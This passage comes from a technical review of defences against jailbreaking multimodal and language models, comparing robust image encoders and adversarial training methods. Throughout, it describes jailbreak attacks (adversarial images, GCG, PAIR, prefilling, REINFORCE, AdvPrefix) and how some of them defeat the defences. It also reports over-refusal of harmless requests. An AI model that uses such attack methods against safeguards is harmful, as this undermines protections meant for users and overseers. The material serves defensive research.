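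An encoder could also pass this test by conveying too little about the image. If LLaVA ignored its images altogether, no image could elicit a harmful answer that the text prompt alone would not. The robust encoders do lose some detail, as LLaVA's caption score on COCO photographs fell from 115.5 with the original encoder to 102.4 with FARE-4 and 88.3 with TeCoA-4. But LLaVA still captions well enough with both that lost detail is unlikely to explain most of the protection.

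A weak attack is a more serious possibility, and Schlarmann and colleagues warned of it. Malik and colleagues attacked the captions of LLaVA with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, and an attack at 8/255 reduced its COCO score from 108.7 to 17.9. An attacker can evidently change this encoder's output greatly at 8/255, yet the jailbreak image gained only three answers at 32/255. Changing the output so that LLaVA complies may be much harder than changing it enough to spoil a caption, or the search may have stopped before finding images that would have worked. The attack's final loss would help to decide between these explanations. If the image made the 66 sentences likely and LLaVA still refused the requests, the search worked and the objective was too narrow. If the sentences stayed unlikely, a better search might succeed.

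The results also differ greatly between kinds of request, which the totals do not show. The next table gives the number of answers without an attack and with one at 64/255.

| Type of request | Requests | Original CLIP | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social groups | 11 | 4 → 11 | 3 → 10 | 3 → 9 |
| Disinformation | 13 | 5 → 13 | 8 → 9 | 8 → 10 |
| Violence and crime | 13 | 1 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
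| Hostility to humanity | 3 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 1 → 2 |

For attacks on social groups, the robust encoders gave almost no protection at this budget: the attack gained seven answers with the original encoder, seven with TeCoA and six with FARE. These requests are the closest in subject to the 66 sentences used to optimise the image. Nearly all of the protection was against requests about disinformation and crime, which the image can affect only if its effect extends beyond the subject of those sentences. An attacker who wanted help with crimes could optimise the image on sentences about crimes, and the first row suggests that the robust encoders might then do much worse than their totals imply. This is only a hypothesis, because the numbers in each row are very small.

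### Toxic continuations of 1,200 prompts

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on a larger scale. They paired each image with about 1,200 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and counted the outputs that Detoxify classed as toxic. Besides CLIP and FARE, they tested Sim-CLIP, a close relative of FARE, and the large encoders AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G. Malik and colleagues published a similar table in 2026. Their best model, in the last row below, combines the encoder AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial training of the projection and the language model.

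| Encoder in LLaVA | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXL-H | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXL-G | 139 | 137 | 231 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with further adversarial training | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At 16/255, every robust encoder reduced the number of toxic outputs by more than half, and AdvXL-G reduced it by three-quarters. At 128/255, LLaVA produced more toxic text with FARE than with no defence.

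This last result is easy to miss because the main text of *Robust-LLaVA* mislabels its counts. It gives the budget as 128/255, but the paper's appendix and the 2026 paper both list the same counts under 64/255. A reader of the main text alone would conclude that FARE reduced toxic outputs from 503 to 299 under the strongest attack, when the appendix shows an increase from 541 to 626.

In the 2026 table, the row for AdvXLCLIP-L without the further adversarial training matches the earlier paper's row for AdvXL-H in all 21 figures (seven measures of toxicity at three budgets). Two different encoders would not produce identical counts throughout, so one of the labels is almost certainly wrong. The rows for FARE and Sim-CLIP are also the same in both papers, although Malik and colleagues describe retraining those encoders at a higher resolution for the later one. Their table shows a fall from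 217 to 196 at 16/255 as the benefit of the further adversarial training, but the comparison does not measure that benefit if the 217 belongs to another encoder.

Neither table reports results without an attack, so the size of the protection is uncertain. If LLaVA would have produced 100 toxic outputs with a harmless picture, whichever encoder it used, then the attack at 16/255 added 473 with the original encoder and 174 with FARE, and FARE prevented 63% of the increase. If the baseline were 250, the attack would have added 323 and 24, and FARE would have prevented 93%. The closest published baseline is MiniGPT-4's 29.1%, or about 350 outputs in 1,200. This exceeds every robust encoder's count at 16/255, so LLaVA's baseline is presumably lower, but it can't be calculated from these papers.

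The counts also vary for reasons unrelated to any defence. With the original encoder, toxic outputs fell from 573 to 503 as the budget rose from 16/255 to 64/255. A larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does, so a perfect search for the most harmful image would have produced at least as many toxic outputs. The attack instead searches for images that make 66 sentences likely, and an image that does this better can produce fewer toxic continuations of other texts. Qi and colleagues found a similar drop in MiniGPT-4, whose compliance with requests about violence and crime fell from 87% at 32/255 to 81% at 64/255.

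FARE's excess of 85 outputs at 128/255 is weak evidence that it makes LLaVA easier to attack, because the undefended model's count varied by 70. It is much stronger evidence that FARE no longer protects the model at that budget. A budget of 128/255 is enough to erase the photograph completely, so this test comes closest to a jailbreaker who can supply any picture. Even then, AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H had roughly half as many toxic outputs as the original encoder.

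Toxic wording is a poor measure of misuse, however. Of the 573 toxic outputs from the undefended model at 16/255, 443 were obscene and only 33 contained a threat. Detoxify detects offensive language, so it would probably rate clear and polite instructions for a crime as harmless.

The breakdown by type of toxicity supports the suspicion about attacks on social groups. At 16/255, the number of outputs that attacked someone's identity was 131 with the original encoder and 12 with FARE. At 64/255 it was 72 and 59, so most of FARE's advantage on this measure had disappeared. Schlarmann and colleagues' 40 requests show the same pattern, since LLaVA with FARE answered 3 of the 11 requests in this category at 16/255 and 9 at 64/255. (The two sets of results diverge from a simple story at 128/255, where FARE had 40 such outputs and the original encoder 104, despite FARE's higher total.)

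A plausible explanation is that ordinary CLIP responds to fine pixel patterns, which an attacker can create with a small perturbation budget. FARE is trained to ignore these, so the attacker needs coarser, more visible patterns, which become possible at a budget somewhere between 32/255 and 64/255. If so, robust training mainly forces attackers to make larger changes to the image, which hinders a stealthy third party much more than a jailbreaker.

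### Adversarial pretraining on captioned pictures

The encoders that did best in these tests differ from FARE mainly in the amount of adversarial training they received and the data used for it. FARE adds a brief period of adversarial training to an already trained CLIP model, whereas the AdvXL encoders were trained adversarially throughout on captioned web images, with CLIP's text encoder embedding the captions. Unlike AdvXLCLIP-L, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G then had a second round of training, on ImageNet labels.

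The table compares the average caption scores that Malik and colleagues measured for each encoder in LLaVA on two datasets. The last column shows scores under their strongest attack, which tries several reference captions and attacks the most resistant images again at higher numerical precision.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | No attack | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 100.3 | 1.1 |
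| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 54.3 | 7.3 |
| FARE | ImageNet pictures, starting from CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| AdvXL-G | Captioned web pictures, then ImageNet labels | 85.7 | 34.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Captioned web pictures | 96.1 | 41.6 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images paired with text is the critical factor, and that scale alone is not enough. Their comparison doesn't separate the two, because ViT-B/16 was trained without captions and at a smaller scale. Isolating the effect of captions would require adversarially training an encoder on an equally large set of images without them.

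Comparing the last two rows is more informative. AdvXL-G has about a billion parameters and AdvXLCLIP-L about 300 million, the same as the original CLIP encoder, yet the smaller model did better both with and without an attack. Size therefore can't explain its advantage. The main difference in training is that AdvXL-G had an extra round on ImageNet labels, which apparently made it lose some of what it had learned about things outside the 1,000 classes. A company that trains its encoder further on labels just before release would risk the same loss.

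Building LLaVA around the new encoder gives the language model a chance to adapt, but adaptation does not make up for an unstable encoder, so it does not explain the robustness by itself. *Robust-LLaVA* includes a control, an ordinary ViT-L encoder trained on ImageNet labels without any attacks. LLaVA wrote good captions with it (a COCO score of 106.5), but an attack at 4/255 lowered the score to 6.7. With the robust ViT-B/16, the score started at only 77.3 and fell to 53.5 under the same attack.

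Adversarially training the language model does not work with an ordinary CLIP encoder either. After such training, LLaVA's captions collapsed. Its accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 54.5% to 36.5% without an attack, and it fell to zero under the strongest attack. Extending the adversarial training to the earlier stage, in which the projection learns to connect the encoder to the language model, did not fix this. Malik and colleagues note that *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a parallel project that combines adversarial pretraining with adversarial instruction tuning, found the same failure with a non-robust CLIP encoder.

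With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training helped modestly but lowered the average caption score on clean images from 96.1 to 92.1. When Malik and colleagues also trained the encoder, the average score under the strongest attack dropped from 43.5 to 35.1. The short training evidently damaged robustness that the encoder had gained from much longer training.

Pairing a robust encoder with an ordinary one doesn't work either. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both AdvXL-G and the original CLIP encoder, each with its own projection. Compared with AdvXL-G alone, this raised the COCO score on clean images from 110.4 to 125.9 but lowered the score under a 4/255 attack from 93.2 to 18.1. The attacker only needs to fool the weaker encoder, because the language model receives the output of both.

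The better encoders also did better when the attacker wanted an exact message. *Robust-LLaVA* repeats the targeted-caption test with three messages and 25 pictures at 8/255. The attack succeeded in all 75 cases with the original encoder, 9 with FARE, 2 with Sim-CLIP and none with AdvXL-G. FARE's 12% is hard to reconcile with the 2026 paper, in which attacks on FARE at this budget largely succeeded. The later paper's FARE encoder takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels instead of 224 by 224, which gives an attacker more pixels to change, but this may not fully explain the difference. Even where FARE blocked the message, the attack still changed the answer. LLaVA's caption score in this test was 53.9 with FARE, compared with 109.6 with AdvXL-G.

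The five encoders in *Robust-LLaVA* allow a rough check of whether robustness on captions predicts robustness to jailbreaks. Ranked from worst to best by COCO score under attack at 8/255, they are the original CLIP (2.4), Sim-CLIP (15.0), FARE (18.0), AdvXL-H (43.9) and AdvXL-G (47.1). Ranking them by number of toxic outputs at 64/255 gives the same order, from 503 for the original CLIP to 137 for AdvXL-G. At 16/255, FARE and Sim-CLIP swap places, and at 128/255 FARE drops to last.

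This suggests that transfer might be predictable, though five encoders are a very small sample. The ranking is a poor guide to how much protection each encoder gives, however. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G had nearly equal caption scores under attack, but AdvXL-H had twice as many toxic outputs at 64/255.

### Sim-CLIP+ and images made on another model

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, report even better results for a defence much like FARE. Their encoder, Sim-CLIP+, receives a clean picture and a perturbed copy, and produces the vectors R_c and R_p. Training brings the directions of the two vectors together:

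$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(R_p,\, \text{sg}(R_c)) + \cos(R_c,\, \text{sg}(R_p))\right]$$

The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the training step treats that vector as a constant. Sim-CLIP+ doesn't use the original CLIP's output as a fixed reference, as FARE does, so an encoder that gave every image the same vector would achieve a perfect score. Stop-gradient is meant to prevent this by holding one vector constant while the other changes, then swapping their roles.

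Hossain and Imteaj used 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and measured the share of outputs with each of several toxic attributes. The table shows the average of these shares.

| Language model in LLaVA | Budget | Original CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 16/255 | 20.8% | 21.0% | 14.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 128/255 | 30.4% | 15.2% | 14.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16/255 | 30.3% | 26.4% | 21.8% |
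| Vicuna-7B | 128/255 | 37.0% | 25.1% | 23.4% |

These figures contradict the larger test. Oddly, FARE gave no protection in the first row, where the budget was small, but good protection in the second, where it was large. This is probably because the experiment tested FARE only with images made to attack ordinary CLIP. Hossain and Imteaj made their images on one surrogate model, the Llama-2 version of LLaVA, and then showed them to every model. Their description does not suggest that they made new images after each change of encoder.

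A test like this can't distinguish robustness from poor attack transfer. Schlarmann and colleagues made images to spoil LLaVA's captions on COCO, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. When they made the images using LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, LLaVA with FARE-4 scored 105.3 on them, about the same as with no attack. When they attacked LLaVA with FARE-4 itself, its score was 40.9. Jailbreak images can also lose most of their effect when transferred to another model. Qi and colleagues found that the best image made on the Llama-2 version of LLaVA raised that model's toxic outputs from 9.2% to 52.3%, while the best images made on two other models raised them to 17.9% and 20.6%.

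There are other reasons for caution about Sim-CLIP+. In several rows of the published results, fewer outputs are counted as having any toxic attribute than as having the specific attribute "toxicity", which is impossible. The table again lacks a no-attack row, and Sim-CLIP+ gives almost the same result at 16/255 and 128/255 in the Llama-2 model, so 14% may be that model's baseline on these prompts. Hossain and Imteaj found that the encoder reduced LLaVA's performance on clean images little or not at all, but Malik and colleagues found that the closely related Sim-CLIP lowered the COCO score from 121.3 to 106.8.

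Hossain and Imteaj also tried an attack whose objective is closer to misuse. ImgJP optimises an image on pairs of harmful questions and answers so that the model is likely to begin its reply with something like "Sure, here's some information". With 25 harmful requests and images made on MiniGPT-4, the success rate against the Vicuna version of LLaVA was 34% with the original encoder, 24% with FARE and 19% with Sim-CLIP+. As in the other tests, the robust encoders lowered the success rate, but the images were again made on a different model, and the set of requests was very small.

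Some jailbreak images contain no optimised pixel pattern. HADES moves the harmful words of a request into the picture as printed text and adds a harmful image from an image generator. *Robust-LLaVA* reports that encoders adversarially trained against small pixel changes give some protection against these attacks, although that training gives little reason to expect it. Across 600 harmful instructions, the average attack success rate was 62% with the original encoder, 56% with either FARE or Sim-CLIP, 48% with AdvXL-G and 45% with AdvXL-H.

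Part of the explanation may be that the robust encoders are bad at reading text in pictures. On TextVQA, a benchmark of this ability, LLaVA answered 44% of questions correctly with the original encoder, 33% with FARE and about 25% with each of the other three. A chatbot that can't read a harmful word in a picture won't act on it. Poor reading can't account for everything, since Sim-CLIP reads no better than the AdvXL encoders and did worse against HADES. But to the extent that poor reading is the explanation, the defence works by making the chatbot less useful, and an attacker could undo it by printing the words larger.

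## Adversarially trained language models against jailbreak prompts

A robust image encoder does not protect against jailbreaks that work through the wording of a request. The language model itself has to resist them, and developers have tried to train it to do so by adapting the adversarial training that made image classifiers more robust. Most of these defences perturb the model's internal vectors during training, use few or none of the prompts that attackers write, and rely on the resulting robustness to carry over to text. Defenders disagree about whether the perturbations should push the model towards harmful answers or whether any disruption is enough.

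### Why defenders perturb vectors instead of words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel in an image slightly, but a token can't be changed slightly, so an attacker working with text has to swap whole tokens. An attacker who can add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 to the end of a request has about 10⁹⁰ endings to choose from.

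Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is the best-known way to search for jailbreak prompts. It uses gradients to shortlist promising single-token substitutions, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. This takes too long to do for every training example. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count 2,570 passes through the model per training example for R2D2, an earlier defence that trains on GCG's output, and 20 for their own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT). *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still gives the computation needed to search for prompts as the reason to train this way.

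CAT perturbs embeddings, the vectors into which the model converts tokens before its first layer. If a harmful request x consists of tokens v₁, …, vₙ, the model receives E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, where no δᵢ may be longer than ε. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's embeddings. Ten gradient steps look for the perturbation that makes a chosen harmful answer ŷ most likely:

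$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \; -\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta)$$

The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta^*) \;+\; \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta^*) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

averaged over the training data. The first term makes a refusal y more likely despite the perturbation (y is always "Sorry, I can't do that"), and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third rewards good answers y_u to ordinary requests x_u, because without it a model can learn to refuse everything.

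The perturbations in this training include practically none of the prompts a jailbreaker would use. The embeddings of two different words usually lie much further apart than the allowed tenth of an embedding's length, so a perturbation usually cannot turn one word into another, and it cannot add words. Low training loss therefore does not guarantee robustness to real jailbreaks. If the training does protect against them, its effects must generalize beyond the perturbations it used.

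### Continuous training against written prompts

Adversarial training protects against some jailbreak prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. CAT made every model more robust on average, although PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B. CAPO, a variant that trains the model to prefer refusals to harmful answers and uses no data on ordinary requests, made Phi-3-Mini resist all three attacks on every request.

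In a control experiment, training the model Gemma with CAPO but without perturbing the embeddings did not make it more robust, so learning the refusals was not enough without the perturbations.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks could stand in for GCG in testing. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size gives with only four data points, and all the models were versions of Gemma trained with different settings. Che and colleagues tested nine more varied versions of Llama and found no clear correlation between how well tampering with a model's internals worked and how well jailbreaks worked.

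Xhonneux and colleagues found that their own models and R2D2 tended to refuse commands and accept the same requests phrased as polite questions, whether or not the requests were harmful. HarmBench phrases its requests as commands, and the training had partly taught the models to recognise that grammatical style. R2D2 would refuse even to tell a story when ordered to. Common benchmarks of ability did not reveal this problem because they omit the formatting that marks a conversation, and the models refused much less without it.

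*MixAT* (2025) retested these defences with more attacks and proposed a combined one. Its perturbation set starts from paraphrases of the harmful request, R(x), and allows a continuous perturbation around each:

$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The paraphrases come from PAP, an attack that rewrites each request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. Half of the training batches use these paraphrases and the other half use the plain requests, with continuous perturbations added to both.

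The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, a model with little safety training. "Any attack" is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of seven methods, including a direct request, succeeded. This is a sensible measure because a real attacker can try several methods. The last column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered in XSTest, a benchmark designed to catch excessive refusal.

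| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 (GCG suffixes) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT (embeddings) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

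(The paper's text gives MixAT's "any attack" rate as 12.5%, which is one request fewer.)

R2D2 and the model trained on paraphrases each did best against the attack it trained on and were much weaker against some other attacks, largely as the pessimistic view of transfer predicts. But both defences also helped against attacks outside their training. R2D2 cut PAIR's success rate from 97.5% to 7.5% without training on PAIR, and paraphrase training did nearly as well.

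MixAT's result is harder to reconcile with the pessimistic view. It trained on neither PAIR nor GCG, yet PAIR failed on every request and GCG succeeded on only five of the 40. When the model was trained on the two kinds of perturbation separately, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests, and the model refused more harmless requests. The continuous perturbation apparently helps more when it starts from a prompt that is already close to a jailbreak.

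MixAT increased refusals much more on other models. The "any attack" rate fell from 90% to 25% on Llama-3-8B and from 100% to 15% on Qwen2.5-14B, but both models then answered only about 40% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with at least 98% before. XSTest chooses requests that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals. Still, part of the measured robustness may come simply from refusing more often, since a model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak. Similarly, an image encoder can block attacks by conveying too little of the picture.

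### Larger models

The retests of CAT in *MixAT* show no sign that robustness transfers better in larger models. After CAT, at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests for Llama-3-8B, 92.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 82.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. However, these models differ in more than size, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied the effect of size more systematically, mostly with language models turned into classifiers. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and did tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether film reviews were positive. Without adversarial training, greater size did not reliably make models more robust. GCG fooled the smallest model on nearly all film reviews and a 12-billion-parameter model on fewer than 20%, but on spam, one model was easier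 to fool than another that was over 50 times smaller.

Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples during adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, although each example took more computation. Their robustness also often transferred better to a new threat model. This supports a moderately hopeful view of transfer, but the attacks on these classifiers were all meant to produce a wrong label, so the results cover new methods of attack, such as a new way of disguising spam, and not new attacker goals.

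The attacker also kept an advantage at every model size Howe and colleagues studied. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attack success rate rose. The advantage shrank as models grew and might eventually shift to the defender if the trend continued, but this extrapolates from models far smaller than today's leading ones.

### Untargeted and targeted latent adversarial training

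Latent adversarial training perturbs activations, the vectors that pass between a model's layers. Researchers hope that these vectors represent concepts more abstractly than embeddings do, so that one perturbation can imitate the effect of many prompts.

Let f be the layers before the perturbation and g the layers after it, so that the model computes g(f(x)). For each request x, let y be the desired answer and ỹ an undesired one. The untargeted form uses the perturbation that most increases the loss on the desired answer:

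$$\delta_{\text{untargeted}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The targeted form uses the perturbation that makes the undesired answer most likely:

$$\delta_{\text{targeted}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

In both cases, the trainer then adjusts the model so that it gives the desired answer despite the perturbation.

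Casper, Schulze and colleagues proposed untargeted latent adversarial training for language models in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). They wanted a defence that works without knowing what the failures are or which inputs cause them, because ordinary adversarial training often doesn't fix failures that differ from the attacks used in training. Their approach applies the stability argument to a language model's internals.

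In theory, the untargeted form gives the stronger guarantee. Suppose y is a refusal and the loss is −log P(y). If training brings the worst loss down to τ, the model refuses with a probability of at least e^(−τ) under every allowed perturbation. All other answers together, including every harmful one, then have a probability of at most 1 − e^(−τ), which is about 4.9% when τ = 0.05. Making one harmful answer unlikely does not guarantee this, because the model could express the same harmful content in many other ways.

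In practice, training does not bring the worst-case loss near zero, so it matters which failures the perturbations find. Suppose a model gives the exact refusal y to a request 90% of the time. An untargeted perturbation can lower this to 5% by making the model write nonsense, or even refuse in different words, because the loss counts only y as correct. Training then teaches the model to recover from nonsense. A targeted perturbation has to find a state in which the model complies, which is the state a jailbreaker also wants to reach.

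*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) compares the two forms directly. Its targeted adversary perturbs Llama-3-8B's embeddings and the activations at four layers to make a harmful answer more likely and a refusal less likely. Its untargeted adversary only makes the refusal less likely. Both versions train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The table gives attack success rates, with refusal training alone (no perturbations) for comparison.

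| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With untargeted perturbations | With targeted perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. AutoPrompt is an earlier method related to GCG.

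Targeted training did at least as well as untargeted training against every attack. Surprisingly, untargeted training left the model more vulnerable to prefilling and GCG than refusal training alone did. Both attacks force or favour a particular compliant opening, which is close to what the targeted adversary does in training, and this similarity may explain much of the targeted version's advantage. It probably can't explain all of it, because PAIR revises its prompts using a judge's score of the response, not the probability of a particular opening, and still succeeded three times as often against the untargeted version.

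A defence that succeeds against a broad goal also covers any narrower goal within it. The untargeted training did not succeed against the broad goal, so the result does not contradict this rule. Dong and colleagues found something similar with images, where training on untargeted examples made a network more robust at the easiest weak point on familiar data.

The absolute success rates depend heavily on which grader is used. Sheshadri and colleagues graded the responses with StrongREJECT, which is strict about what counts as a useful harmful answer. Regrading the responses with HarmBench's classifier raised PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 54.0% against the original model and from 3.3% to 9.3% against the targeted version. Targeted training still did much better than refusal training alone, but the 3.3% figure should not be read as the chance that a jailbreak works.

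The measured rate of refusing harmless requests also depends on the test. The targeted model complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests that Sheshadri and colleagues generated, but when *MixAT* tested the released model on XSTest, it answered only 63.6%. At least one attack succeeded against it on 40% of harmful requests. A version retrained from the published code answered 84.4% of the harmless requests but was vulnerable on 67.5% of the harmful ones, so the original robustness was not easy to reproduce.

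### Perturbations without a harmful target

More recently, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the perturbations have to aim at a harmful answer. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, they argue that targeted training is too narrow because each perturbation pushes the model towards one fixed answer, while real jailbreaks produce compliance in many forms, such as role play, computer code or another language.

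Their adversary learns a set of directions v₁, …, v_K and adds one at a time to the activations at an early layer. For each direction v_k, it measures the resulting shift c_k at a later layer, averaged over a batch of harmful requests. It chooses the directions to maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix C = [c₁, …, c_K].

This objective rewards shifts that are large and differ from one another. For example, two shifts of length 1 that point the same way have singular values of √2 and 0, so the norm is 1.41. If they are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and the norm is 2. Because each c_k is an average over requests, a direction scores well only if it pushes the model the same way on many of them. The directions found with this objective produce harmful answers in several of the styles that jailbreaks produce, even though the formula contains no harmful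 answer.

The table compares this method with targeted latent training on three models. The attack columns give StrongREJECT scores, which rate how harmful the answers are from 0 to 100. The average covers seven attacks, including CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks. The last column shows how often each model refused harmless borderline requests.

| Model | Training | Average score | CodeChameleon | Harmless requests refused |
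|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| | Targeted | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| | Target-free | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| | Targeted | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| | Target-free | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| | Targeted | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
| | Target-free | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

The target-free method gained most against CodeChameleon, where targeted training hardly helped. On Llama-3-8B, the average over the other six attacks fell only from 4.5 to 3.5, and few-shot attacks did slightly better against the target-free version. The lower rate of refusals may be partly due to the training data, which included 1,000 harmless borderline requests from the benchmark used to measure refusals, though not the requests used in the measurement.

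These results don't show that untargeted training is better than targeted training in general. The untargeted adversary that Sheshadri and colleagues tested searches for any way to prevent a refusal, while Chen and colleagues' adversary searches for many strong and distinct ways to change the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues attribute their gains to this variety, and found that 64 of the most dissimilar directions protected Qwen2.5-7B as well as all 512. But targeted training in that experiment used one direction aimed at one answer, so the comparison varied both the number of directions and the presence of a target. Training on 64 different harmful answers would more fairly test whether the target itself is a handicap.

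With this method, the model still learns what counts as harm. The adversary learns its directions from harmful requests, and the trainer then teaches the model to refuse those requests under every direction. The same is true of both versions that Sheshadri and colleagues compared. So the perturbation doesn't have to target a named harm, but every experiment here that protected a model against jailbreaks trained it on harmful requests. The robust image encoders, by contrast, reduced harmful answers after training only on ordinary photographs.

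### The same defence against a different objective

All the comparisons so far vary the defence. It is equally informative to keep the defence fixed and change what the attacker optimises. GCG and its relatives usually try to make the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", on the assumption that a model which starts to comply will carry on:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \; -\log p_\theta(\text{“Sure, here is …”} \mid \tilde{x})$$

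The assumption can fail in two ways. If a prompt makes this opening 90% likely but the model then refuses 95% of the time, the attack has nearly achieved its objective but yields a harmful answer only 4.5% of the time. Another prompt might make the model comply half the time with a different opening, and the attack would discard it because the chosen opening remained unlikely.

Geisler and colleagues, in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), replaced the phrase with a reward for harmful content. The attack samples complete answers from the model, has a judge score their harmfulness, and looks for the prompt x̃ with the highest expected score:

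$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\big[\text{Reward}(y, \tilde{x})\big]$$

If the reward is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, this expectation is the probability of a harmful answer. The attack can't differentiate through the judge, so it uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the gradient from sampled answers and raises their probability in proportion to their reward. The objective therefore adapts to the form of compliance the model is most prone to.

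One of the defences they attacked was circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024. This method fine-tunes the model so that its activations on a collection of harmful text point at right angles to those of the original model, while its activations on ordinary text stay the same. It does this without simulating an attacker. The training is meant to remove the internal state the model needs to continue a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it. A circuit-broken model that starts to comply tends to break off or produce nonsense. Like FARE, the defence works on representations and is meant to protect against unforeseen attacks, but it starts from examples of the harm.

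Against a Llama-3 model with circuit breakers, attacks using the usual objective, a fixed agreeable opening, succeeded on 2% of requests, while attacks using the reward objective succeeded on 50%. Much of the defence's apparent robustness therefore came from optimising the attack for the wrong objective. A fixed opening is a particularly poor proxy for success against this defence, because circuit breakers act on harmful content and a few agreeable words contain none.

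A smaller change to the attack's objective can have a similar effect. Zhu, Amos and colleagues still aimed for a fixed opening to the model's answer, but chose it separately for each model, favouring openings that the model was likely to produce and that usually led to a harmful answer. Their method, AdvPrefix, raised GCG's success rate against Llama-3 from 14% to 80%. Llama-3 had ordinary safety training and no circuit breakers, so the problem is not limited to one defence.

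These results also cast doubt on the GCG figures for CAT, MixAT and latent training. Those tests used attacks that aimed at fixed answers, and the targeted defences had trained against much the same objective. The measured robustness may be real but could shrink considerably when the attacker pursues harmful content directly. With circuit breakers, half of the requests still produced no harmful answer, but a 50% attack success rate means much weaker protection than 2% suggests.

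### Activation consistency training

Recent work has begun to test defences against attackers who learn from the defended model's answers. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, studied five models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering, among them Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-E4B. Their defence trains on pairs of prompts, a plain harmful request and a rewritten version that jailbreaks the undefended model. It minimises

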